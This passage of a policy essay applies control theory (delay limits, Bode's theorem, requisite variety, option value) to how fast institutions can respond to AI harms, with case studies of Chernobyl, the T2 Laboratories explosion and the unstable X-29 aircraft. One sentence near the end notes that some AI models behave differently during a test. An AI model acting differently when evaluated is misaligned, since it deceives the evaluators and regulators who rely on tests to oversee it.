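The 2/*a* limit applies when the delay is uncertain. If a controller has the exact delay and growth rate, it can calculate the present value from the old one, and control is then possible in theory however long the delay. In practice, this leaves very little room for error. Engineers measure that room by the loop's peak sensitivity, the factor by which feedback magnifies the disturbances it handles worst. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives a lower bound on peak sensitivity of *e*<sup>*aR*</sup>, the factor by which the quantity grows during the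 delay.

With a doubling time of four months and a delay of a year, the peak sensitivity is therefore at least 8 for any controller. A peak of 2 guarantees that the loop stays stable even if the reaction is twice as strong as intended. A peak of 8 guarantees stability only if the reaction is at most 14% stronger than intended.

For a safe design, Åström requires *aR* to be below 0.33 when balancing an upright stick, which means the delay must be less than about half a doubling time. A person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond can balance a stick longer than half a metre, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres. Shorter sticks fall faster, so a person can balance a broom but not a pencil. By the same rule, the response time would have to be under 42 days for a doubling time of 89 days, under 1.9 months for one of four months and under 3.3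 months for one of seven months. A slower loop may still work, but smaller mistakes will upset it.

Some processes also move the wrong way before the right way. A government that announces a ban for next year may cause companies to release products before the deadline. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives the limit for a simple process of this kind as 2/*a* − 2/*z*, where 1/*z* is roughly how long the wrong-way movement lasts. If that movement lasts two months, the limit for a four-month doubling time falls from 11.5 months to 7.5. Delay itself has much the same effect, and Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, teaches students to treat a delay of *R* as a wrong-way response with *z* = 2/*R*.

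A theorem by the American engineer Hendrik Bode rules out a controller that handles everything well. Let *S*(*ω*) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance that recurs at frequency *ω*. For a process with a single growing component, and provided that the loop's reaction fades quickly enough at high frequencies,

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = π*a*.

Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Åström and Murray describe control design as moving this burden from one range of frequencies to another. The faster the uncontrolled system grows, the more the total amplification must exceed the total suppression, measured on a logarithmic scale. An agency that tunes its procedures to steady trends will therefore handle some other pattern of events worse than if it had not reacted at all.

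### Having enough different responses

Responding quickly does little good if an institution has no suitable response. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety. Suppose *d* different disturbances can occur, a regulator has *r* possible responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *d*/*r*. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible, so if only one is acceptable, the regulator can't guarantee it.

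An agency that can only approve or ban a model has no suitable response when a risk calls for licensing certain users, changing the model or warning hospitals, even if it can decide within a day. Giving it more powers would help only if it used them. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do in practice, and only the second counts towards Ashby's requirement.

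A control system has to take measurements often enough to keep up with changes in what it controls. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room comfortable, even with a powerful boiler, because the weather changes many times between readings. An annual survey of AI use has the same weakness if what it measures changes every few months.

Under Ashby's law, two disturbances count as different only if the same response to both would lead to different outcomes, so a new event doesn't always require a new response. A bank that no longer accepts voices as proof of identity, for example, needs no more responses for twelve new voice-imitation models than for one.

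### How far the results carry over to AI

Most of these results concern a quantity that somebody wants to hold at a target, and hardly anyone wants to hold AI capability at one. In the equations, *x* therefore has to stand for a particular harm or hazard, which has its own growth rate. A model's time horizon is not a measure of danger, because a model may not need a long horizon to imitate a voice, and a model that can work alone for a week may do only harmless work.

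Damage may grow at a very different rate from capability. If the damage from some misuse rose with the square root of the time horizon, a horizon that doubled every four months would make the damage double every eight, and the tolerable delays would be twice as long. If the damage rose with the square of the horizon, they would be half as long. For most hazards nobody knows how damage depends on the horizon, so the table of tolerable delays can't show that a regulator who needs a year is too slow for AI.

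The equations fit best when a harm spreads by copying, as with a worm or a method of fraud that passes from one gang to another. The relevant doubling time is then the harm's own. If a worm doubles every day, defenders who react only to the number of infected machines have to complete the whole feedback loop in under 35 hours. Legislation is too slow for that, though automatic updates may be fast enough.

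The equations are too optimistic in one respect, because they put no limit on how strongly the controller can act. Suppose fraudulent websites double every four months and the police can close 100 a month. Once there are more than about 577 sites, new ones open faster than the police can close them, and the police can't catch up unless growth slows. If closures take effect a year after the count that prompted them, the number of sites grows eightfold in the meantime, so the police would have to act on a count of 72, when the problem still looked small. Once developers have published a model's weights, institutions have almost no power to reduce the number of copies, even at the start.

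In other respects the equations are too pessimistic. They let the controller subtract from *x* but never change *a*, whereas a rule can reduce the growth rate, for example by limiting the computing power that goes into new models. Whether a delay is tolerable depends on the product *aR*, so lengthening a harm's doubling time from four months to eight would do as much for stability as cutting the response time from a year to six months. This supports the view that slowing AI can substitute for speeding up institutions, but it equally supports speeding up institutions instead. Control theory cannot determine which would be cheaper or politically possible.

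A standing rule can also make the loop unnecessary. In the voice-imitation example, the last bank changed its identity check after 53 weeks, longer than the tolerable delay in every row of the table. The order still ended that kind of fraud, because nobody had to adjust it to each month's figures. But a standing rule has to cover what changes, and thresholds for training compute no longer cover every way of improving a model.

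In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a capability-control gap as the difference between what AI systems can do that matters and what institutions can do to govern them. They argue that the gap isn't necessarily widening, and safeguards aren't necessarily failing, when important changes come more often than institutions can assess and answer them. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready. Control may also remain adequate as the gap widens if the safeguards started with a large margin, though a constant gap may already be unsafe.

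Sienicki and Sienicki's argument is conceptual, and they admit that capability and control have no common scale for measuring the gap between them. The argument shows that slow institutions don't necessarily fail, but it doesn't show that today's restrictions are adequate. Postponement is the more important of their two exceptions. If a developer waits for each check before deploying, the hazard doesn't grow in the meantime, so a long delay slows deployment without making it less safe. This works only if competitors wait too and the harm can't begin during training or testing. Sienicki and Sienicki think repeated lag becomes worrying when developers deploy important changes before anyone can assess or constrain their effects, and they leave the question of how often that happens to evidence from actual development and deployment.

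## Acting on forecasts or waiting for evidence

An institution that gets feedback too late can act on a forecast instead. Engineers call this feedforward. A heating system with a sensor on the outside wall can turn up the boiler when a cold front arrives, before the rooms have cooled. The delay in detecting a cold room then matters much less, but errors in the forecast matter more, because the outside sensor doesn't measure the temperature of the rooms. Feedforward helps only if the forecast's error is smaller than the disturbance it is meant to cancel.

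For a regulator, feedforward means requiring a test or restricting a use before anyone has shown harm. Whether this is better than waiting depends on how much harm the delay could allow and how much the regulator would learn in the meantime.

### Why the case for acting can weaken

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that for some AI risks, the case for a rule can grow weaker as evidence accumulates. It compares these risks to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the virus has spread, when officials know least about it. A flaw in an automated stock-trading tool could present the same problem if thousands of connected firms used the tool.

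Kolt and colleagues add that when a harm spreads exponentially, the damage from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early precautions often only adds up. If a worm doubles every day, three days of delay leave eight times as many machines infected, while three days of unnecessary precautions are three times as burdensome as one. They would therefore let regulators tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is a form of the precautionary principle, which allows action before anyone has conclusively established a risk. Critics object that following the principle means giving up the benefits of new technology without weighing them. Kolt and colleagues answer that cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution when delay does so much harm.

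The answer is convincing for harms that spread by copying or through connected systems. But the claim that the harm from early action only adds up, without compounding, is weaker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that premature rules can favour large incumbents over start-ups and concentrate power in a few companies. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted because of a rule. These harms may compound over many years.

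### Starting earlier or finishing faster

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tries to quantify the benefit of an early start using a model with two logistic (S-shaped) curves. One represents the spread of AI's effects through society, and the other represents how far institutions cover those effects. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while the first is higher. Kim took the timing from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release and was scheduled to apply generally two years after that.

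In the model, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout from two years to one cuts it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that starting early matters about twice as much as carrying out the rules quickly.

Most of this difference comes from the shape of the institutional curve. Kim assumes that institutions cover 10% of AI's effects when the rollout starts and 90% when it ends, so they reach the halfway point at

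start + ½ × rollout.

Starting a year earlier brings the halfway point forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year brings it forward by only six months. With a start only six months earlier, Kim's equations would give a reduction of about 33%, nearly the same as for the shorter rollout. If a rule changes nothing until a compliance deadline at the end of the rollout, saving a year before or during the rollout brings protection forward by a year.

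The size of the burden also depends on how fast AI's effects on society grow. Kim assumes that they grow as fast as computing power for training, which doubles every six months, and that the whole capability turns into social impact. If only half of it did, the burden would be about two-thirds smaller, although an early start would still help more than a faster rollout. If the effects followed the share of US firms that reported using AI, the burden would be only about 2% of Kim's figure, and institutions would overtake adoption within a year and a half of ChatGPT's release. That slower growth is probably more realistic for job losses than for fraud.

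The model also leaves out the drawbacks of acting early and the chance that an early rule is a bad one, so it can't show that acting early is worthwhile. Kim, an independent researcher, presents the percentages as illustrations of a structural trend rather than predictions, and recommends guidelines or other soft law as a quick first step. That recommendation seems reasonable, but it is based more on general reasoning than on the 64.2% figure.

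### What waiting is worth

The case for waiting uses an idea from finance called a real option, which is the right to decide later. If a company can build a factory now or next year, an expected profit isn't enough reason to build now, because next year the company will know more about demand. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that legislators hold the same kind of option over AI and should count its value before they give it up. He also argues that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

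An option has value only if its holder can use it later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites three conditions from earlier research: a credible right, a limited loss and a meaningful decision still to come. A regulator that takes longer to respond than the harm takes to occur doesn't meet the last condition. If an industry becomes entrenched in the meantime, as Collingridge feared, the regulator may have a right to regulate that it can't use in practice. Rinehart suggests that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if there is still time to act.

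Option value can also favour early action. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts how the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to change course as new information arrives has value. A temporary ban on publishing a model's weights preserves that ability, because a government can lift the ban but nobody can recall published weights. Waiting preserves it when the proposed action is a permanent statute that creates new agencies and powerful beneficiaries, since such a statute is much harder to reverse than a temporary ban.

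### Brainard's smaller dose

A regulator may also know that a problem exists but not how well a remedy will work. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out what a policymaker should do then. Suppose the policymaker wants to close a gap *g*. Each unit of policy closes β of it on average, but the effect varies with a standard deviation of σ. If the cost of missing the target rises with the square of the miss, and the policy's effect is independent of other shocks, the best dose is

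(*g*/β) × 1/(1 + σ²/β²).

If σ is half of β, the best dose is 80% of the one that would close the gap on average. If σ equals β, the best dose is half. The full dose hits the target on average, but its results vary more than those of a smaller dose. Uncertainty about other shocks doesn't change the best dose, because those shocks add the same variation whatever the policymaker does. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell (2018), then chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared the principle to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown.

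The formula never gives a dose of zero, so it supports a mild rule rather than a strict one or none at all. It also has exceptions. Powell mentions severe events such as financial crises, where doing too little does more harm than doing too much. Economists at the Banque de France found that if firms know the central bank will respond weakly, they expect higher inflation and raise their prices, which makes inflation worse. AI companies that expect mild enforcement might similarly take fewer precautions.

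Another exception, which matters more for harms that grow, comes from work by the economist Ulf Söderström that the Banque de France also cites. He showed that a central bank should respond more strongly if it doesn't know how long inflation shocks last, because an unknown amount of whatever inflation it leaves uncorrected will carry over. The same reasoning favours a stronger response to a method of fraud that spreads from gang to gang at an unknown rate.

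Powell's speech also describes two occasions on which the Federal Reserve had to choose between its estimates and the evidence. In the 1970s it relied on an estimate of the unemployment rate the economy could sustain without rising inflation. The estimate was much too low, so officials kept policy too loose while inflation rose towards double digits. In 1996 the estimate was too high, and many officials wanted to raise interest rates before the inflation they expected. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, repeatedly persuaded them to wait one more meeting. They raised rates only once in more than two years, and inflation fell.

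These episodes support paying attention to what has already happened when estimates are poor. But waiting carried little risk in 1996, because the committee met about every six weeks and the public expected inflation to stay low. A legislature that may not return to a subject for years takes a much larger risk when it waits.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If governments act on little evidence, they may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

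An early rule can target the wrong thing, as happened with the thresholds for training compute. Correcting it takes a second decision and a second implementation, and companies have to comply with the old rule in the meantime. A mistaken rule therefore does more harm the longer it takes to amend.

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Governments can get it sooner by requiring disclosure and incident reports and by protecting whistleblowers. Several jurisdictions have begun to do this, though Bengio and colleagues say it is too early to know how useful the measures are.

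Better forecasts would also ease the dilemma, but AI forecasts have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions. They also describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, underestimated progress on benchmarks, including one in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment much more reliable than predictions of particular dates. A government can therefore have good reason to hire evaluators even if it doesn't know what year a dangerous capability will arrive.

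Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early because this unpredictability means the evidence may come too late. Rinehart would wait, since a rule written under uncertainty may miss the problem. Which argument is stronger depends on how much harm a misdirected rule would do compared with a late one.

### A decision with numbers

When the voice-imitating model from the earlier example finishes training, a forecaster tells the banking regulator that there is a 20% chance that criminals will use it to steal €100 million. The regulator can order the banks to change their identity checks immediately, which would cost €10 million and prevent the thefts, or it can wait for evidence. Waiting has a 50% chance of revealing whether the forecast is right. If the forecast is right, there is a 10% chance that the whole €100 million will be lost for good before the wait ends. If the money has not been lost,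 the regulator can still prevent the thefts.

Write *p* for the probability that the forecast is right, *L* for the loss, *C* for the cost of changing the checks, *q* for the chance that waiting reveals the truth and *s* for the chance that a real harm is irreversible by then. If waiting reveals nothing, the regulator still orders the change, because the expected loss it can still prevent (€18 million) exceeds the cost. The expected cost of waiting is

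*psL* + *qp*(1 − *s*)*C* + (1 − *q*)*C*.

This comes to €2 million for acting too late, €0.9 million for changes that the evidence supports and €5 million for changes made without new evidence. The total is €7.9 million, which is less than the €10 million for acting now, so the regulator should wait. Acting early is cheaper only if

*psL* > *qC*[1 − *p*(1 − *s*)].

The left side is the expected loss from being too late, and the right side is the expected saving from not changing the checks when the evidence shows that the change would be pointless.

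| | In the example | Acting early is cheaper if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm (*p*) | 20% | above 34% |
| Cost of acting (*C*) | €10 million | below €4.9 million |
| Chance that waiting reveals the truth (*q*) | 50% | below 24% |
| Chance that harm is irreversible by then (*s*) | 10% | above 21% |
| Size of the loss (*L*) | €100 million | above €205 million |

Each row changes only one value. If *s* is zero, waiting is never more expensive than acting early, however likely the harm is. A loss that doubled every four months would grow from €100 million to €205 million in a little over four months, so a regulator could be wrong to wait a second time even if the first wait was justified.

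A bad forecast is also costly in this example. If the true probability is 20% but the forecaster says 40%, the regulator acts early and spends an average of €2.1 million more than it would by waiting. If the true probability is 40% but the forecaster says 20%, the regulator waits, which costs an average of €0.8 million more than acting. If the loss were €150 million, the second mistake would be more expensive, at €2.8 million compared with €1.1 million for the first.

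A quick test may be better than either acting on a forecast or waiting for evidence. Suppose a test costs €1 million and has a 50% chance of settling the question immediately, and the regulator can still wait if it doesn't. The expected cost then falls to about €6 million. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar case for firms, which can run a small pilot to learn about AI before committing to it. The pilot is worth paying for only if it changes the firm's options when it makes the later decision.

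### Between forecast and proof

Kolt and colleagues and Rinehart want different things from lawmakers, but under both their theories, irreversible harm and a long response time favour acting early, while reversible harm and poor forecasts favour waiting. Similarly, in climate economics, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

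Triggers are a middle option between acting on forecasts and waiting for evidence. An institution chooses its response early but waits for a specified sign before acting. Most of the decision delay is then over before the sign appears, and preparation can also shorten the implementation delay. In the example, this would reduce *s*, which makes waiting safer.

The evidence needed to trigger a response should depend on the harm. Sarma and colleagues want demonstrated capabilities to trigger security measures before developers deploy a model. Governments can wait for changes in jobs and wages before helping displaced workers, but they need years to build the programmes that would deliver this help, so they have to start building them earlier. The kind of limit also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI, each of which fixes one outcome and leaves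 another uncertain. A limit on risk leaves the date uncertain, and the reverse is true of a deadline.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers would work well. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people disagree about what they mean once a model crosses them. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer triggers that make governments reassess their plans, for example when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. This lowers the risk of a mistaken automatic response, but governments still have to decide what to do after the trigger, which leaves much of the delay in place.

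## How engineers control processes faster than their operators

Industrial plants routinely rely on automatic triggers because some machines can fail before anyone has time to reassess a plan. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine because they are too slow. They may eventually work out why it does what it does, but not necessarily before it has finished its task.

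Wiener gave the everyday example of a driver who may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it. He also described the owner of a factory that automatically makes as many bottles as possible, who may go bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The long information delay can ruin him even if the machines aren't especially fast. Wiener compared the problem to a nerve disorder in which a patient is strong enough to stand but falls over because his muscles no longer send signals about the position of his limbs.

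Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose. That was already difficult in 1960, when programs that learned to play draughts could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and aircraft industries have found other ways to keep control, and some of their failures are well documented.

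### Nuclear reactors and delayed neutrons

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The power stays constant if each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. Suppose instead that each is larger by a small fraction ρ, the excess reactivity, and that a neutron lasts for a time *l* before a nucleus absorbs it. The number of neutrons then grows as

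*n*(*t*) = *n*(0) *e*<sup>*ρt*/*l*</sup>.

The reactor period, *l*/ρ, is the time in which the power rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, so the power doubles in about 0.7 periods.

A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates the neutron lifetime, *l*, at 60 millionths of a second. With one extra neutron per thousand (ρ = 0.001), the period would be 0.06 seconds and the power would rise about 17 million times in one second. *Lecture 19 notes*, from Brigham Young University (BYU), assume a neutron lifetime 3.5 times as long and still get a 117-fold rise in one second.

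Reactors are controllable because about 0.7% of the neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning that they appear at the moment of fission. The delayed ones come from fragments of the split nuclei, which release them as they decay, after 12.5 seconds on average according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*. With an excess of 0.001, the prompt neutrons can't keep the chain reaction going by themselves, because without the delayed ones each generation would be about 0.6% smaller than the last. The power can therefore rise only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. If β is the delayed share and λ the rate at which the fragments decay, the period is roughly

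(β − ρ)/(λρ).

The IAEA uses β = 0.007 and λ = 0.0813 per second for a typical small research reactor. These values give the following periods.

| Excess reactivity | Period if all neutrons were prompt | Period with delayed neutrons | Growth in power during a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 seconds | 74 seconds | 1.1 times |
| 0.0025 | 0.024 seconds | 22 seconds | 1.6 times |
| 0.005 | 0.012 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 7.6 times |
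| 0.012 | 0.005 seconds | 0.012 seconds | far more than a reactor could survive |

The formula fails once the excess passes 0.007, because the prompt neutrons can then sustain the growth alone. Engineers call a reactor in this state prompt critical. In the last row, the period depends on the prompt lifetime and on how far the excess is above 0.007. All the figures apply at low power, before heat changes the reaction.

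An operator who needs ten seconds to react is safe in the first row but in trouble in the third, where the excess is only five times as large. Designers therefore limit how large the excess can become. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the American atomic bomb project, describes a typical early reactor in which the excess would be only 0.01 with every control removed. A single control rod could change it by no more than 0.002. Since about 1% of the neutrons in the project's measurements were delayed, a mistake with one rod would have used up at most a fifth of the safe range.

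Control rods absorb neutrons, which reduces the rate at which the reactor's power grows. Inserting them late still stops the rise, though at a higher power, provided that the rods work and the reactor is intact.

### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 could lose the protection of its delayed neutrons. Water flowing through it absorbed some neutrons, so when the water boiled away, the chain reaction sped up and produced more steam. A later IAEA report on the causes estimated that losing all the water would have an effect four to five times the delayed neutrons' share, far beyond prompt critical. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, hotter fuel slowed the reaction enough to outweigh this effect at normal power, but not below about 20% of full power. On the night of the accident, the operators were running an electrical test at about 6%.

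All three delays were long compared with the process. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still provided took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. Their lower ends also had graphite sections, which at first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and increased the reaction there.

The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts the start of the Chernobyl test at 1:23:04 a.m. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later, and within three more seconds alarms signalled a runaway rise in power. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) estimated from the final rise that the power was doubling roughly every 0.4 seconds. At that rate, it could have doubled more than 40 times before the control rods were fully inserted, so the surge destroyed the reactor before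 the rods could stop it.

Stein also calculated that a deviation in the reactor grew about as fast as the tilt of a three-metre stick, which a person can balance easily. Human reflexes were therefore fast enough, but the rods moved too slowly, and nearly all of them were so far out that their first movement did no good.

Accounts differ on how much the operators were to blame. Soviet experts told a 1986 meeting that the operators had broken safety rules, and Stein follows their version in a 1989 lecture. He argues that automatic shutdown circuits would have saved the plant if the operators had been unable to disable them. The IAEA's later report contradicts both points. No rule forbade running the reactor at such low power, though one should have. The turbine shutdown signal that the operators had blocked would probably not have saved the reactor, and might have destroyed it slightly earlier.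 The IAEA's account deserves more weight because it draws on information about the rods that the Soviet experts left out in 1986. It leaves open whether the rods or the falling flow of water started the final rise in power.

Engineers at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had found the flaw in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. The institutions responsible had about three years to prevent an explosion that took seconds.

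### Time for the operators

Nuclear regulators now expect a plant's design to allow for the time operators need to respond. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, aims for safety systems that keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without anyone having to start, adjust or disable them. Operators may help during that time, but the plant's safety shouldn't depend on it.

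An American standard, ANS-58.8, sets minimum times that a safety analysis must allow for an operator's action. According to GlobalSpec's summary, the standard helps designers decide which actions a person may carry out and which need an automatic system. If an accident leaves less than the minimum time, the designer has to automate the action or change the plant so that nobody needs to act so soon, and can't promise better training instead.

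### Chemical reactors and the time to maximum rate

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and heat speeds them up. As a batch warms, its heat output rises roughly exponentially, while a cooling jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between it and the batch. Above a certain temperature the jacket can't keep up, and the batch heats itself faster and faster, a process chemists call thermal runaway.

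They measure how long the operators have by the time to maximum rate, which runs from a total loss of cooling to the moment when the reaction is fastest. For a simple reaction it is approximately

*cGT*²/(*qE*),

where *c* is the mixture's heat capacity, *G* the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the heat output per kilogram at that temperature. *E*, the activation energy, measures how strongly the reaction speeds up with warming. Take an invented mixture that gives off 10 watts per kilogram at 127°C, with *c* at 2,000 joules per kilogram and degree and *E* at 100,000 joules per mole.

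| Temperature when cooling fails | Rate of warming at that moment | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 83°C | 0.4°C an hour | 24 hours |
| 127°C | 0.3°C a minute | 44 minutes |
| 147°C | 1.3°C a minute | 12 minutes |
| 167°C | 4.6°C a minute | 3.5 minutes |

At 127°C, the temperature rises by a third of a degree a minute, which hardly looks like an emergency, but by 147°C almost three-quarters of the time left before the reaction reaches its maximum rate has passed. Many companies calculate the temperature at which the reaction would take 24 hours to reach that rate and try to stay below it, so that staff have a day to notice and repair a failed cooler.

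Operators at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, had far less time to respond. The company made a petrol additive by heating sodium metal with other chemicals in a 9,300-litre reactor. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the operator normally began cooling at about 182°C. In the Board's laboratory tests, a second reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, began above 199°C and heated the mixture by 1,300°C a minute. The operator therefore had a margin of only about 17°C to bring the temperature under control before a reaction began that nobody could stop.

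On 19 December 2007, the reactor's temperature kept rising after the operator began cooling it. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague telephone the two owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem. They returned, and one of them went to the reactor, told a worker that he expected a fire and motioned employees to get away. At 1:33 p.m. the reactor exploded with the force of about 640 kilograms of TNT. The blast killed four people, including that owner, and injured 32.

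Ten minutes would have been plenty of time for an automatic valve to respond, but it was very little for two owners to come back, find the fault and think of a remedy. The plant's cooling system had no backup that the operator could switch on at once, and the current procedures contained no instructions for a loss of cooling, although earlier versions had.

T2 did have an automatic safety device, a metal disk that would burst and let gas escape, but its threshold of about 28 bar was too high. The Board found that a disk set at about 5 bar would probably have burst during the first reaction, and the boiling liquids would have carried away heat and ingredients. With the disk set at 28 bar, a relief opening of any size was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun.

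The company also had warnings before the accident. Its first full-size batch produced unexpected heat, the fifth ran out of control, and the tenth also overheated. T2 changed the recipe and later made each batch a third larger. The accident happened during batch 175, so the earlier batches without disaster had shown little about how much safety margin remained. The owners had tested the chemistry about 110 times in a one-litre vessel, but a 9,300-litre vessel of the same shape has only about a twenty-first as much surface per litre for losing heat. The Board's main finding was that T2 had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction.

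### Aircraft that nobody can fly by hand

Aircraft designers sometimes make an aeroplane unstable on purpose. In a stable aeroplane, the tail usually has to push downward to keep the nose level, which wastes lift. An unstable aeroplane can be more efficient and turn faster, but if its nose rises slightly, the extra lift pushes the nose up further.

In "Respect the Unstable", the printed version of his 1989 lecture, Stein uses the X-29 as an example, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions, a deviation in its pitch doubled in about 0.12 seconds. He says flying it without a computer would have been like balancing a stick 30 centimetres long.

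Computers are much faster than pilots, but the X-29's sensors, hydraulics and airframe also limited how quickly its controls could respond reliably. Above a certain frequency, the fuselage began to bend. Stein's rule of thumb is that the fastest reliable control response should be at least ten times the rate at which the aircraft's instability grows. For the X-29 it was less than seven times, and several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military safety margins. The aircraft flew only with special permission to miss them. It completed 374 test flights without an accident, which is some evidence that the standard margins were cautious.

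The teams found this limit late, after heated arguments, because their design software had obscured it. They could have found it before designing anything by using Bode's theorem, which rules out a controller that handles everything well. They needed only the growth rate and the speed of the slowest parts.

Even a well-designed controller can fail when its actuator saturates, or reaches its limit. An aircraft's control surfaces, for example, have a maximum speed. They can correct a small disturbance, but after a larger one they lag behind even at full speed, so the aircraft tilts further and needs a larger correction. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, the aircraft recovered after one pilot command but went out of control after a slightly larger one. An unstable machine is therefore safe only within a certain range. Similarly, the police in the earlier example could keep up with fraudulent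 websites only below a certain number.

A Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989 because of oscillations of this kind, although its deviations grew only about half as fast as the X-29's. Saab redesigned the controls, but another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign solved the problem.

A pilot who can't fly an aircraft by hand also can't take over when its computer fails. Designers therefore install several computers and let the majority decide. Surviving *f* failures this way takes 2*f* + 1 computers. But identical computers share any mistake in their design. The X-29 carried three simpler analogue controllers as a backup to its three digital ones. The Airbus A320 airliner, which is stable but depends on electronic controls, uses processors of two makes and runs software that separate teams wrote in different programming languages.

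### What the industries do about it

These industries slow the process where they can, rather than making their operators faster. Delayed neutrons do this naturally in reactors, and chemical plants can do it by adding an ingredient gradually, so that little of it is available to react at any time. Engineers also prefer processes that limit themselves. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical for a moment, which is possible because the fuel weakens the chain reaction as it heats up. This protection is part of the fuel, so it acts without the delay of a sensor, a person or a moving rod.

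If a process can still get out of control, engineers add automatic trips, which shut it down at a fixed threshold. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall too far. Engineers also keep a margin long enough for people to respond, as in the 24-hour temperature and the 30-minute rule. If they can't get enough margin, they can refuse to build the machine. Boeing's designers told Stein that they were unlikely to build an unstable airliner with electronic controls unless it was supersonic.

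These measures depend on one another. A trip is useless if the actuator is too slow, as at Chernobyl, or if the threshold is too high, as at T2. A margin lasts only until someone uses it to increase output.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Engineers can write equations for a reactor or an aircraft and measure the hazard directly, as a temperature or a number of neutrons. A laboratory can test a few grams of a mixture before a plant makes tonnes of it. But AI hazards have no agreed unit, and estimates of how fast capabilities double differ by more than a factor of two. Some models, unlike chemicals, also behave differently during a test. A regulator therefore can't calculate an AI equivalent of the 24-hour temperature, or check whether its controls are ten times faster than the hazard.

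Authority over AI is also more scattered. The foreman at Chernobyl could order the shutdown of the whole reactor, but nobody can order the shutdown of all AI. A company can stop only its own models, and a government can stop only the companies within its reach. Competitors beyond their control can carry on and may win the customers.

Unlike neutrons in a reactor, companies adapt to the rules meant to control them. A trip that depends on a published test score would give them a reason to keep the score down without making the model safer.

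The contrast is partly too flattering to industry, though. T2's owners didn't know how their process behaved, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't understand why so many rods had to stay in the reactor. Outside demands also reduced the margins. The grid controller delayed the shutdown at Chernobyl because the grid needed the power, and the reactor then spent about 11 hours at half power, which helped to create the unstable conditions of the test. In both accidents, organisations failed to obtain or use available knowledge. This failure makes the two cases less reassuring, but also more relevant to AI governance than the physics makes them.

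AI developers have one advantage over a plant operator. A runaway reaction continues without anyone deciding that it should, but a company can postpone training a larger model, releasing it or connecting it to the internet, as long as the weights stay private.

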